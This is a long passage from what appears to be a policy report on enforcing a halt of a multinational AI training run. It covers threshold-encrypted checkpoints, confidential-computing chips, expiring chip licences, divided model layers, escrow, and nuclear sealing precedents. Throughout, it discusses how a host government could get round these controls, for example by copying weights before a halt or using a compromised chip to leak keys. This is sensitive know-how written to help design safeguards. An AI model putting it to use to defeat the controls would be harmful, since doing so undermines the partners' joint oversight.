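Desmedt and Frankel's scheme still required a trusted centre to choose the private key and hand out the shares. The centre could then be destroyed, but nine governments would have to believe that it had not kept a copy of the key. *Joint key generation* removes the need for a centre. Each founder picks a random polynomial and secretly sends every other founder one value of it. Each founder then adds the values it has received to its own, and the total is its share of a new secret. That secret is the sum of the nine polynomials' values at zero. Nobody ever calculates this sum, and five founders who pool everything they know still cannot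 work it out.

This is essentially a protocol by Torben Pedersen. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and colleagues, 2007) showed that it is secure enough for certain uses. Choosing between Pedersen's protocol and the paper's own means trading off the strength of the security proof, computation and communication. Speed is not an obstacle, since *Adaptive Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Cryptosystems* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2026) reports software that created a key for 16 participants on several continents in 310 milliseconds.

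A dishonest founder could send out values that do not lie on one curve, so that some groups of six would later get nonsense when they decrypt. Paul Feldman's method detects this. The founder publishes g raised to each coefficient of the curve, which in the example gives 8⁷ = 72, 8³ = 100 and 8⁵ = 14. Holder 1, whose share is 15, calculates 8¹⁵ = 66 and compares it with 72·100·14, which also reduces to 66. A false share would give a different number.

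Checks do not stop a founder from sabotaging the procedure. In most protocols of the usual kind, a single malicious participant can prevent the group from creating any key, according to the abstract of a workshop talk published by NIST (2023). This would be annoying, but it would happen before the run, when the partners can still refuse to start training.

Theft over a long period is a bigger worry. If a halt lasts for years, a spy agency can steal one share now and another the next year. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes how the holders can replace all the shares without changing the secret. Each holder picks a random polynomial that is zero at x = 0 and gives every holder one of its values, and everyone adds the values they receive to their old share. If these polynomials add up to 2x + x² in the example, the five shares become 1, 7, 8, 4 and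 12. The first three still give the secret, since 3·1 − 3·7 + 8 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. A thief who stole 15 and 16 before the renewal and 8 after it gets 3·15 − 3·16 + 8 = 5 instead of 7.

In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret must be protected for five years. If the holders renew their shares weekly, a thief has one week, rather than five years, to steal enough of them. The holders must also erase their old shares, because any six from the same week could still recover the secret. The original method assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders at any time, which means at most four of nine. A threshold of six is meant to withstand an attacker who controls five, so partners who chose it would need a later renewal method that handles a dishonest majority, such as the one in *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016).

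### The state of the standards

Governments usually want standardised cryptography for their most sensitive secrets, but NIST has no standard for threshold decryption yet. In January 2026, NIST asked research teams to submit specifications, open-source code and performance tests. The call is meant to produce reference material and, around 2027, a first report. According to NIST's project page, teams had presented 60 previews of their planned submissions by October, and the deadlines for full submissions are still to be confirmed.

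Most of the previews concern digital signatures or other tools. Only seven deal with public-key encryption, and only two of those (Holocron and THQC) are in the category for encryption methods that NIST has standardised or plans to standardise. The call also requires teams to discuss how holders could renew their shares, but does not require them to build a way to do so. A multinational project that started soon would have to commission its own system and have several governments examine it.

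A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms and so break ElGamal. NIST plans to disallow the vulnerable public-key methods in its own standards by 2035. Someone who copies an encrypted checkpoint today could keep it until such a machine exists and decrypt it then. The model may be obsolete by that time, but partners who expect a long halt could combine an older method with a quantum-resistant one, so that an attacker would have to break both. Or they could divide the file key directly by Shamir's method, which no computer can break. They would then have to trust the machine that divides the key and the one that reassembles it when they resume.

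### Six of nine founders

Under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, any four founders can block decryption. The United States holds one share, so it needs five partners to decrypt. The other eight founders can decrypt without it, even if two of them refuse. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 56 include the United States and 28 do not.

| Founders needed to decrypt | Founders needed to block | Partners the United States needs | Can the other eight decrypt without it? |
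|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | No |

The choice of founders matters as much as the number. With a threshold of five, the five founders that already share intelligence could open the checkpoint alone. With a threshold of six, they would need one more country, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could prevent a restart only if all four refused. A threshold of seven would let any three of those four prevent it.

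These numbers assume one share per founder. Shamir notes that more important holders can receive several shares, and the United States might ask for this because it would have 52% of the votes. If the project issued 100 shares in proportion to equity and set the threshold at 67, the United States would need 15 more shares to decrypt the checkpoint, but the other holders together could not decrypt it without the United States.

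No threshold can protect fully against both misuse and obstruction. Das and colleagues note that if half or more of the holders may be dishonest, a scheme cannot both keep the secret and guarantee that the honest holders can decrypt. A six-of-nine scheme keeps the secret from five colluding founders, but four who refuse or have lost their shares can lock the model permanently. This trade-off suits a halt, which is meant to keep the model closed until enough partners agree.

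MacAskill's draft treaty, published in Forethought's newsletter, has no rule for resuming a halted run. Giving each founder one key share would also partly make up for this, because the United States could win a vote to restart the run and still be unable to read the checkpoint. However, the draft obliges members to abide by the organisation's other agreements, so the United States could argue that founders who withhold their shares after a valid vote are in breach. The treaty would have to state that a founder may refuse to provide its share.

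### Whether locked checkpoints prevent a restart

The argument that threshold encryption prevents a unilateral restart has four premises:

1. The training system encrypted every checkpoint it saved.
2. No party has seen a key that opens one.
3. Too few founders will collude, give in to pressure or lose their shares to thieves for anyone to gather six.
4. No readable copy of the weights survives elsewhere.

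If all four are true, a country that wants to carry on alone has only encrypted files, and must repeat the run from scratch.

The need to recover from crashes makes the first premise doubtful. Engineers who need to load the latest checkpoint within minutes will not want to wait for six governments each time. They will be tempted to leave recent checkpoints readable or encrypt them with an ordinary key, so the most valuable copies would be unprotected when a halt was called. The founders could avoid this by running servers that automatically contribute their key shares whenever the training system requests them. To call a halt, four founders would switch off their servers, and nobody could load an encrypted checkpoint from then on. This seems workable, but the shares would have to be online throughout the run, where hackers can reach them.

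Joint key generation secures the second premise for the private key but not for the file keys. A machine on the host's territory creates each file key, uses it and is supposed to delete it. A host that tampered with the software could record the key. This would be much easier to hide than copying the weights from the same machines, because the weights take up 2 TB and a key is only 32 bytes, which fit on a slip of paper. The host may also be allowed to keep the encrypted checkpoint, and then it would need only the recorded key to decrypt it. This is a good reason to place the encrypted files in joint custody too.

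Desmedt and Frankel warned that holders who know one another might find the temptation to collude irresistible, and proposed keeping their identities secret from outsiders. Governments cannot join a treaty anonymously, although they can hide which officials keep a share and where. If six founders openly agree to resume, they are following the rule. But the United States could secretly obtain five shares by threatening to withdraw military protection, promising early access to the model, or spying. The encryption scheme would not reveal this, because copying a share leaves the original unchanged and anyone with six shares can calculate the private key unobserved.

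The founders can make this harder. Once the run has stopped, they have no routine use for the shares and can keep them offline except during renewal. A spy agency would then have to steal shares from five governments between two renewals. Political pressure is harder to counter, because it can work on several allies at once, and renewal doesn't protect against a government that hands over its current share. The third premise is therefore a judgement about alliances, and it looks weakest where the founders depend on the host for their defence.

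The fourth premise does not hold during training, because the chips compute with unencrypted weights. If each site trains a full copy of the model, a host can copy all 2 TB of weights over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes, and encrypting checkpoints later does not protect that copy. Dividing the model's layers among countries would help, as would chips that shield their memory from their owner, to the extent that such shielding works.

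This also makes the encryption less effective against a US takeover of the data centres, the case MacAskill proposes it for. If the model is running when the takeover happens, the seized machines contain readable weights. The partners would have to shut the machines down and clear their memory before the host could copy the weights.

How long the encryption delays a government from finishing the run alone therefore depends on when that government decides to defect. Suppose the United States secretly copied the weights and optimizer state on day 50 of the 100-day run, and the partners halted it on day 60. With its half of the machines, the United States would need 100 days to finish from its copy, compared with 80 from the locked checkpoint, so the encryption would delay it by 20 days. If it kept no copy and decided to defect only after the halt, perhaps under a new president, it would have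 to start from the beginning and train for 200 days, which is 120 days longer than from the locked checkpoint.

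## Controls on the chips, where the model cannot stay encrypted

Threshold encryption protects checkpoints in storage, but not the readable weights in the chips' memory during training. The partners can narrow this gap in four ways. They can use chips that shield the weights from whoever owns the machines, or chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence. They can train on weights that stay encrypted, or that no country has in full. Each partner can also own some of the chips and destroy them if another partner breaks the agreement. Shielding, encrypting or dividing the weights protects the model itself, even if the host has other data centres. Licences and destruction only disable particular chips, so a host with enough other chips can carry on.

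### Chips that shield the weights from their owner

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a machine that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware also signs a report on the software it loaded at startup, a step called *attestation*. Outsiders can trace this signature to the manufacturer, which lets them check what is running before they trust it (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

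In a shared project, the founders could make attestation a condition for opening a checkpoint:

1. The chips start in protected mode, load the training program and send every founder a signed report on it.
2. Each founder compares the report with the program that all nine have approved.
3. If they match, six founders contribute their parts of the decryption in a form that only these chips can read.
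4. The chips recover the file key, open the checkpoint and train. They encrypt each new checkpoint before it leaves the protected area.

The file key would then exist only inside protected hardware, so a host could no longer record it just by tampering with the software. To halt the run, the founders would stop contributing.

This works today on a small scale. On a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid found that protection made training about 10 to 13% slower with 16-bit numbers and 24% slower with 8-bit numbers. The whole slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between chips. Running a finished model was only 1 to 3% slower.

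A trillion-weight model's 14 TB of weights and optimizer state would fill at least 77 B200 chips, or ten servers, and a fast run would use thousands of chips. Chips in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but protected mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the main processors on both sides. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that the link between the newer B300 chip and its main processor carried 11 GB per second in protected mode, compared with 55 GB without protection. Running many processes in parallel raised the protected rate to 34 GB per second. A planned standard would let network cards join the protected area, but the hardware that Asad and Grunseid tested did not support it yet. Neither team measured training across several servers.

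Protected groups on the B300 can contain one, two, four or eight chips. The chips restrict access to their memory but do not encrypt the weights stored there, so anyone who gets past the restriction can read them. Yin and Wang also point out that users cannot yet verify the software that controls the links between chips. The operator runs that software, and in a shared project the operator might be the host. Yin and Wang, like Asad and Grunseid, work for companies in the protected computing business, and Asad and Grunseid state that they measured the protection's overhead without testing whether it holds. Researchers with physical access to the machines have already defeated protection of this kind.

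Sealed enclosures could make physical attacks harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures whose encryption key depends on measurements of the enclosure itself. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the key is lost, even if the power is off. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that AI chips are difficult to seal this way because cooling and fast data links have to pass through the wall.

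Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer. The chips in these tests came from Nvidia and Intel, both American companies. If the US government were prepared to seize a data centre, it might also order them to vouch for a false report. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. They also propose taking apart random samples of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

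### Chips that need a fresh licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of tiny *security blocks* into each AI chip. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as routing data, and does it only while it has an allowance left:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes on to whoever authorises its use.
2. The authoriser signs this number with a private key. The signature is the licence.
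3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

Nobody can use a licence twice, because the block generates a new number for each one. The chip contains only the public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret that would help to forge licences. To run the chip without a licence, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the neighbouring circuits. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

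Petrie uses expiring licences because an "off" signal might never reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a host that restored power after MacAskill's kill switches had cut it would still need new licences.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre. If the founders refused to renew a three-day licence, the United States could keep training for up to three days, less than 4% of the 80 days it needs to finish the halted run. Several parties can share the signing key, so the founders could require six of nine to approve a licence, as they would to open a checkpoint.

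Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) go further and would add a *guarantee processor* to each device to check the AI chip's work against agreed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) combines this processor with a secure enclosure and a method for forming encrypted clusters. In the basic scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of major states must all sign any change to the rules. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, and the chips then lock unless they receive a new version or enough of the states have signed an extension.

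This scheme is meant to prevent governments from abusing their power over other countries' chips, and some of its options would undermine a halt. Three months is long enough for the United States to finish the run under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a single state extend the rules, and accepting an operating licence from any one of several major states, so that no government could shut down another's chips on its own. If the United States were one of those states, it could license the seized chips itself. Partners who want to enforce a halt would need licences that expire quickly and each require several signatures.

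None of this will be ready soon, since Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and even longer to displace the existing ones. He mainly considers attacks by a secret private project with a billion dollars. A seizing host fits his harder "ambitious" threat model, in which a state openly unlocks chips in its possession. Aarne and Petrie do not expect enclosures to be fully tamper-proof at first. They would rely on random inspections to discourage tampering, but a seizing host could turn the inspectors away.

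US lawmakers are considering a much weaker control, the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could do this, although an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirement "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking would not help against a host that seizes chips on its own territory, because the chips would not have to move.

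### Training on encrypted or divided weights

In principle, the founders could train the model without decrypting the weights. *Homomorphic encryption* would let them add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. In *multiparty computation*, they would instead split every weight into shares using Shamir's method and calculate with the shares.

Adding two secrets is easy because each holder can add its own shares, and the totals are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder. With a threshold of six, each secret is encoded in a curve of degree five, and multiplying two such curves gives a curve of degree ten. Determining that curve takes eleven points, but there are only nine founders. They would have to use a more elaborate method or lower the threshold to five, and a threshold of five would let the five countries that share intelligence reconstruct the model by themselves.

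Each founder would also have to do the entire calculation on its own shares. A smaller founder with a sixteenth of the machines would need 1,600 days for a run planned for 100, not counting the time the countries would spend exchanging messages. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) dismisses cryptographic solutions as having too much overhead to be practical at scale, but gives no figure.

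One proposal that needs much less computation is for participants to divide the model's layers among themselves and keep changing the pieces, so that pieces from different dates do not fit together. The aim is that no group can extract the model with less computing power than it would take to train one from scratch, a goal taken from *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024).

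For example, if one participant multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, together they multiply by 30. The first participant picks a random number, say 2, doubles its own factor to 12 and has the second halve its factor to 2.5. The product is still 30. They later repeat this with the number 5, which makes the factors 60 and 0.5. A thief who took the 12 before the second change and the 0.5 after it has factors that multiply to 6 instead of 30.

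In a real model, the factors are large matrices and the random numbers are random rotations. The participants delete these rotations after use. Rescaling the matrices repaired the damaged model in Kim's experiments, but it does not reverse an unknown rotation.

Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, an old, small language model, with the Muon optimizer, because rotations do not change how Muon trains. The final error was practically the same as in ordinary training. Changing the pieces every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time. They also combined mismatched pieces of a model with about a billion weights. The resulting model at first performed no better than one with random weights, and repairing it through further training took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train it from scratch. They ran all these tests as simulations on a single machine.

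The method is designed for a network of many participants, each with a tiny share of the machines, who might leave and rejoin under new names to collect more layers. But in a project with nine governments, the United States would have half of the machines and could keep the same 48 of 96 layers throughout the run. Changing the pieces would still protect against espionage, because layers that US spies stole from Japan one month would not fit with those they stole from South Korea the next. Regularly renewing key shares protects them in much the same way.

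Suppose the United States nevertheless collected a complete but mismatched set of layers before the run stopped on day 60. If the 60% figure also held for a trillion-weight model, repairing the set would take at least 72 days on the US half of the machines. Finishing the training would take another 80 days, for a total of at least 152, compared with 200 for repeating the run.

Long and colleagues keep several copies of each piece so that training can continue when participants drop out. This makes a halt harder to enforce, because the run could also continue after a founder withdrew in protest. The researchers acknowledge that their method makes a model harder to inspect or disable. If partners want each founder to be able to stop the run, they would have to keep only one working copy of each piece, and a crash at any site would then interrupt everyone.

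### Partners that destroy their own chips

MacAskill offers a milder alternative to kill switches, in which each founder can destroy only its own chips. He credits the idea to Lukas Finnveden in Forethought's newsletter edition of the proposal. MacAskill does not explain where each founder's chips would be or how the founder would destroy them.

Being able to destroy their own chips helps the other founders restrain a host from seizing its data centres only if they own chips there. If the United States owned every chip on its territory, the other founders could destroy only the chips they have at home, and the seized half would remain intact.

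They would then have to destroy those chips from abroad. Engineers can design hardware that destroys itself, but a command from Tokyo will not reach a chip in Texas if the host has cut the cables. A chip could instead destroy itself when it stops receiving messages from its owner, but then an ordinary network failure could ruin thousands of chips. An expired licence also stops a disconnected chip, but the owner can renew the licence later so that the chip runs again.

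Destruction has the advantage of being irreversible. After a seizure, the United States could press five allies to sign new licences, but pressure cannot repair a burnt-out chip. A founder can also destroy its chips without a vote. If those chips held layers of which the host had no other copy, destroying them would leave a gap in the model.

### A seizure minutes before the halt

Suppose that on day 60 the United States seizes its site ten minutes before the halt takes effect. The table gives rough estimates of how long the United States would then need to finish the run, either on the seized chips alone or on those plus an equal number in other data centres. The estimates assume that each control works as intended and that every site has a full copy of the model, except where the layers are divided. The estimates for destruction also assume that the other founders own half of the chips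 at the seized site.

| Control | Seized chips only | As many chips again elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 40 days |
| Protected chips | 200 days | 100 days |
| Licences | Impossible once they expire | 80 days |
| Layers divided among countries | 80 to 200 days | 40 to 100 days |
| Destruction of half the seized chips | 160 days | 53 days |
| Protected chips and licences | Impossible once they expire | 200 days |

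The range for divided layers is wide because the United States would have half the model and have to retrain the rest. Long and colleagues mention this kind of attack but do not measure the resources it would take. Training on encrypted weights would give the same result as protected chips if it were practical.

Licences are the strongest control if the host has no other chips, but they do little if it has plenty, because it could send the readable weights elsewhere. Over a 100-gigabit connection, this would take under three of its ten minutes. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that when rules apply only to certain data centres, a government willing to break them openly can move its work to chips without the controls. To prevent this, nearly all powerful AI chips would need licences, or the partners would have to monitor the host's other data centres.

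A host that only wants to adapt the model has little need for the seized chips. Training it on another 21.6 billion tokens, a thousandth of the full run, would take ten days on a hundredth of the project's machines. Petrie suggests that future licences might let chips run only particular weights. The founders could then block the halted model while allowing other work on the chips, but the host could still run the model on chips that don't need such licences.

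Aarne and Petrie think a shared international project would not itself need FlexHEG, because the technology mainly lets countries check one another's work without revealing secrets. They would use it to verify that nobody trains frontier models outside the project. But a project with a dominant host could also use it inside its own data centres to prevent the weights from moving to unapproved chips.

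A host that seized protected chips could leave the approved program running. Training would continue for a while but would produce only encrypted checkpoints that the host could not open. To use the chips for its own purposes, the host would have to restart them, which would erase the weights from their memory.

This changes if the United States has secretly broken into one of the protected chips before the seizure. In the last ten minutes before the halt, the other founders' servers are still contributing to decryption and cannot tell that the chip is compromised. The chip could request the file key for the latest checkpoint and pass it to the host. Aarne and Petrie also warn that compromising a single device may be enough to extract a model. The United States would then have the whole model and could finish training it in 80 days on the seized chips, as if they had never been protected.

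## Escrow: placing the halted model in joint custody

Encryption and chip controls leave a halted run's files and machines where they were when training stopped, so half of the machines would still be in the United States. With *escrow*, the founders of a shared AI project could instead hand parts of the halted run to a custodian, who may release them only on agreed conditions. Businesses use a similar arrangement when a third party holds a buyer's deposit until both sides have done what they promised.

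### Files, key shares and machines

A custodian could hold the encrypted checkpoint, a share of the decryption key, or the hardware. Each arrangement protects against a different way of restarting the run.

Custody of the encrypted files guards against a stolen key. A host that has secretly recorded a checkpoint's file key cannot use it if the 14 TB checkpoint is abroad and the host has no other copy. However, the host could have kept a copy, because its own machines wrote the file and it fits on a single large hard drive.

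The founders already control the private key jointly, but a custodian could hold a second key. The training system would encrypt each file key with the founders' joint key and then encrypt the result with the custodian's key, so opening a checkpoint would take six founders and the custodian. This would help if the United States pressured five allies, because a custodian outside the alliance would also have to agree. It would also give the custodian a veto, and if the custodian lost its key, nobody could open the checkpoint.

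Machines are harder to hand over, because nobody is likely to ship thousands of servers abroad. A custodian would have to seal them in place or remove a small part they need. Iran did something similar with one group of uranium centrifuges under its 2015 nuclear agreement. It removed the rotors and electrical systems and injected epoxy resin into the pipes, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016). In a data centre, the custodian might take the equipment that connects the servers, without which the chips cannot work together on a large run. The host could buy replacements, though perhaps not quickly or in secret.

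| In escrow | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted files | Opening a checkpoint with a stolen key | Copies that the host made before handing over the files |
| A key or key shares | Opening a checkpoint without the custodian | Training from readable copies of the weights |
| Chips or essential parts | Training on those machines | Training on other machines |

In the example of the 100-day run, custody of the files and keys would delay the United States by 120 days, but only if it had no readable copy. If it had one, only custody of the chips would still delay it.

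### Who could hold them

A custodian that holds only encrypted files can't read the model, so the founders need to ask whether it would keep the files safe and whether it would hand them to the wrong party under pressure.

A neutral state, such as Switzerland, has its own police and courts and does not depend on American troops for its defence. But the United States would have only one government to threaten with sanctions, and spies would have only one building to break into. An international agency answers to many governments and can employ specialists in seals and inspections, but its vault would still be in some country's territory, and it would have no police of its own. An international agency is a much better custodian of files in a vault abroad than of machines in the host's own data centres.

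If the founders kept the files themselves, each could store a complete encrypted copy. Losing one copy would then do no harm, but the host would need only a stolen key to decrypt its own. Dividing the encrypted file among several sites would be safer. The mathematics used to divide a key can also turn the 14 TB file into nine pieces of 2.3 TB each, any six of which can rebuild it. The model would survive even if fire or war destroyed three sites.

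The founders should not keep all nine pieces, because a host that persuaded five allies would then get both the file and the key from the same governments. If the United States and four other founders keep one piece each, and neutral states and an agency keep the remaining four, the five founders cannot rebuild the file without an outsider, and the United States cannot rebuild it with only the four outsiders. This arrangement seems better than any single custodian, though it means guarding more sites.

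People from several countries already share control of the internet's *root key signing key*, the starting point of a chain of digital signatures that lets computers check whether an internet address is genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices locked in safes. Volunteers from around the world have keys to safe-deposit boxes, and at least three of them must attend each ceremony at which ICANN uses the root key (APNIC, *Drilling for the KSK*, 2020).

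On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff were replacing the locks on two safes when one lock failed and the safe would not open. *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), a statement from IANA, the ICANN department responsible for the key, announced that the key itself was not at risk. ICANN considered moving the ceremony from El Segundo, California, to its replica facility in Culpeper, Virginia, according to its *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). Workers eventually drilled the safe open, and Kim Davies, the ICANN vice-president in charge of IANA, then announced that the ceremony would go ahead while they finished installing a new lock.

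An earlier problem took longer to solve and delayed ICANN's first replacement of the root key by a year. ICANN had planned the change for 11 October 2017 but called it off two weeks beforehand, as CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) reported. New data suggested that many network operators' systems might not be ready for the new key. ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018, with few problems, according to BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test*.

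Neither problem exposed the key. Both caused delays, which matter a great deal for the internet but hardly at all for a model that is supposed to stay locked. The drilled safe is more worrying as a precedent for escrow, because both facilities are in the United States and whoever controls a building can drill its safes without the foreign volunteers' keys. Only the tamper-resistant devices would then protect the root key. For a halted model, the foreign holders would need to keep something indispensable in their own countries, such as key shares or pieces of the file, rather than just keys to a box on the host's territory.

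### Proving that the file still exists

Founders who give up their copies will want to know that the custodian has not lost or damaged the file. Without that assurance, any founder hoping to resume the run later would have a good excuse for keeping a secret backup.

The founders can use a *fingerprint* to check that the custodian still has the file. This is a 32-byte number that a computer calculates from the whole file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. The founders need to ask for a different fingerprint each time, in a way the custodian cannot predict, because otherwise it could keep the 32 bytes and throw the file away. Before the handover, they could pick 120 random numbers, put each in front of the file in turn, and calculate the fingerprint of the combination. They keep the numbers and the answers secret. Each month they send the custodian one number, and it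 must read all 14 TB to work out the answer, which takes about four hours at 1 GB per second. The answer reveals nothing about the model. The founders run out of numbers after ten years.

*Proofs of retrievability*, which cryptographers have studied since 2007, avoid this limit. One version works as follows:

1. The founders cut the encrypted file into 14 million blocks of 1 MB and calculate a fingerprint of each. They combine these fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, until a single fingerprint remains. They publish it.
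2. An auditor picks 300 blocks at random.
3. The custodian returns those blocks, together with the few intermediate fingerprints that connect each one to the published number.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation. If a block is missing or altered, the result will not match.

If the custodian has lost 1% of the blocks, the 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. They would almost certainly miss a single lost block, so the founders add spare data before the handover. With a tenth more blocks and an ideal error-correcting code, they could rebuild the file after losing any 9% of the blocks. The chance that all 300 samples would miss a larger loss is less than one in a trillion, so if the custodian passes the check, the file is almost certainly recoverable. The blocks are encrypted, so the auditor cannot read the samples.

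In 2026, advocates of preserving retired AI models proposed that developers regularly publish such proofs, under the name *proof of retention*. The method takes little computation and no new mathematics, but a developer could register a file of zeros and prove only that it kept that file. An independent party must therefore confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the real model. In a shared project, the protected chips could calculate the fingerprint while they write the last checkpoint, using a program that all the founders have approved.

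A proof of retention shows that at least one copy exists. For a halt, the partners mainly need to know that there are no others, which the proof can't show. A custodian that had secretly given the host a copy would still pass every check. Even if a thief had taken the file and left nothing behind, the custodian could pass by getting the answers from the thief.

### What happened to sealed and destroyed nuclear equipment

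Nobody has put a halted model in escrow. The closest precedents are the nuclear agreements with North Korea and Iran. Both countries agreed to stop using certain equipment and kept it on their own territory, where international inspectors monitored it.

North Korea agreed in October 1994 to freeze its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors sealed them and stayed on site for eight years. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and the consortium carrying out the agreement suspended fuel oil deliveries. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes what followed. On 12 December 2002, North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. On 21 December, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor.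 The next day, they cut those at the pool holding over 8,000 spent fuel rods. By 24 December, they had also unsealed the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. The last inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

The seals worked as designed. Inspectors stood by while the North Koreans switched off the cameras, as one of their managers recalled in an IAEA account, and an IAEA press release (2002) reported the unsealing of the pool the day it happened. Other governments had nine days' notice before North Korea cut any seals and about six more months before it finished reprocessing the rods, which it said it had done by the end of June 2003. They made little use of that time. The IAEA's board passed two resolutions, and in April the UN Security Council expressed its "concern", according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North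 Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The pattern soon repeated. Inspectors confirmed in July 2007 that North Korea had shut down the plants again. On 14 April 2009, North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and they removed their seals the next day. On 25 April, it announced that it was reprocessing fuel, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011).

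In June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower on television, and the United States eased its sanctions and began removing the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* reported. But the tower was replaceable, and on 2 April 2013 North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor. 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) describes how it could connect the reactor to a new pump house nearby instead of rebuilding the tower. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) noted new trenches that seemed to serve the same purpose. From late August, satellite images showed steam and cooling water, signs that the reactor was running, according to an IAEA report quoted by VOA.

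Under its nuclear agreement, which took effect in January 2016, Iran stored all but 5,060 of its more than 18,000 basic IR-1 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. It also stored its more powerful IR-2m machines. They went into a hall of the same enrichment plant at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated Iran's breakout time at between 7 and 13 months. The lower figure assumed that Iran would reinstall the stored IR-2m machines. Storing those machines instead of destroying them could therefore have shortened the other parties' warning by up to six months.

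The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) gives some idea of how fast Iran could expand enrichment. On 4 December 2020, Iran gave notice that it would install three more groups of IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz, and the first was enriching uranium 57 days later. The report does not specify whether these centrifuges came from storage. The equipment still in storage was being monitored at that time, and Iran was also making parts for new centrifuges.

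A smaller episode in 2022 illustrates how little a seal delays a restart. Iran had moved machines that make centrifuge parts to Natanz, where the IAEA could tell from its intact seals that they were not running, Crisis Group reported. On 12 April, the agency finished installing cameras and removed the seals. The next day, Iran announced that the machines would start work immediately, and it did not let the agency see the footage, according to a later Crisis Group report.

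At the Arak reactor, by contrast, Iran removed the *calandria*, the vessel that forms the reactor's core, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA verified in January 2016 that the calandria was unusable. Five years later, Iran had still not resumed building the reactor to its original design. The concrete may not be the only reason, since Iran was working on a new design and may not have wanted the old one. In January 2019, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on Iranian television that the country had secretly bought spare tubes like those it had filled with concrete.

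| Equipment | What the parties did with it | How fast its owner could use it again |
|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon reactor | Sealed it until December 2002 | One to two months, by North Korea's own forecast |
| Yongbyon fuel rods | Sealed them until December 2002 | About six months to reprocess all of them |
| Yongbyon reprocessing plant | Sealed it again from 2007 | Ten days after inspectors removed the seals in 2009 |
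| Yongbyon cooling tower | Demolished it in June 2008 | Under five months from the announced restart |
| Iran's machines for centrifuge parts | Sealed them after moving them to Natanz | One day after inspectors removed the seals in 2022 |
| Arak reactor core | Filled it with concrete by January 2016 | Not rebuilt to the original design by February 2021 |

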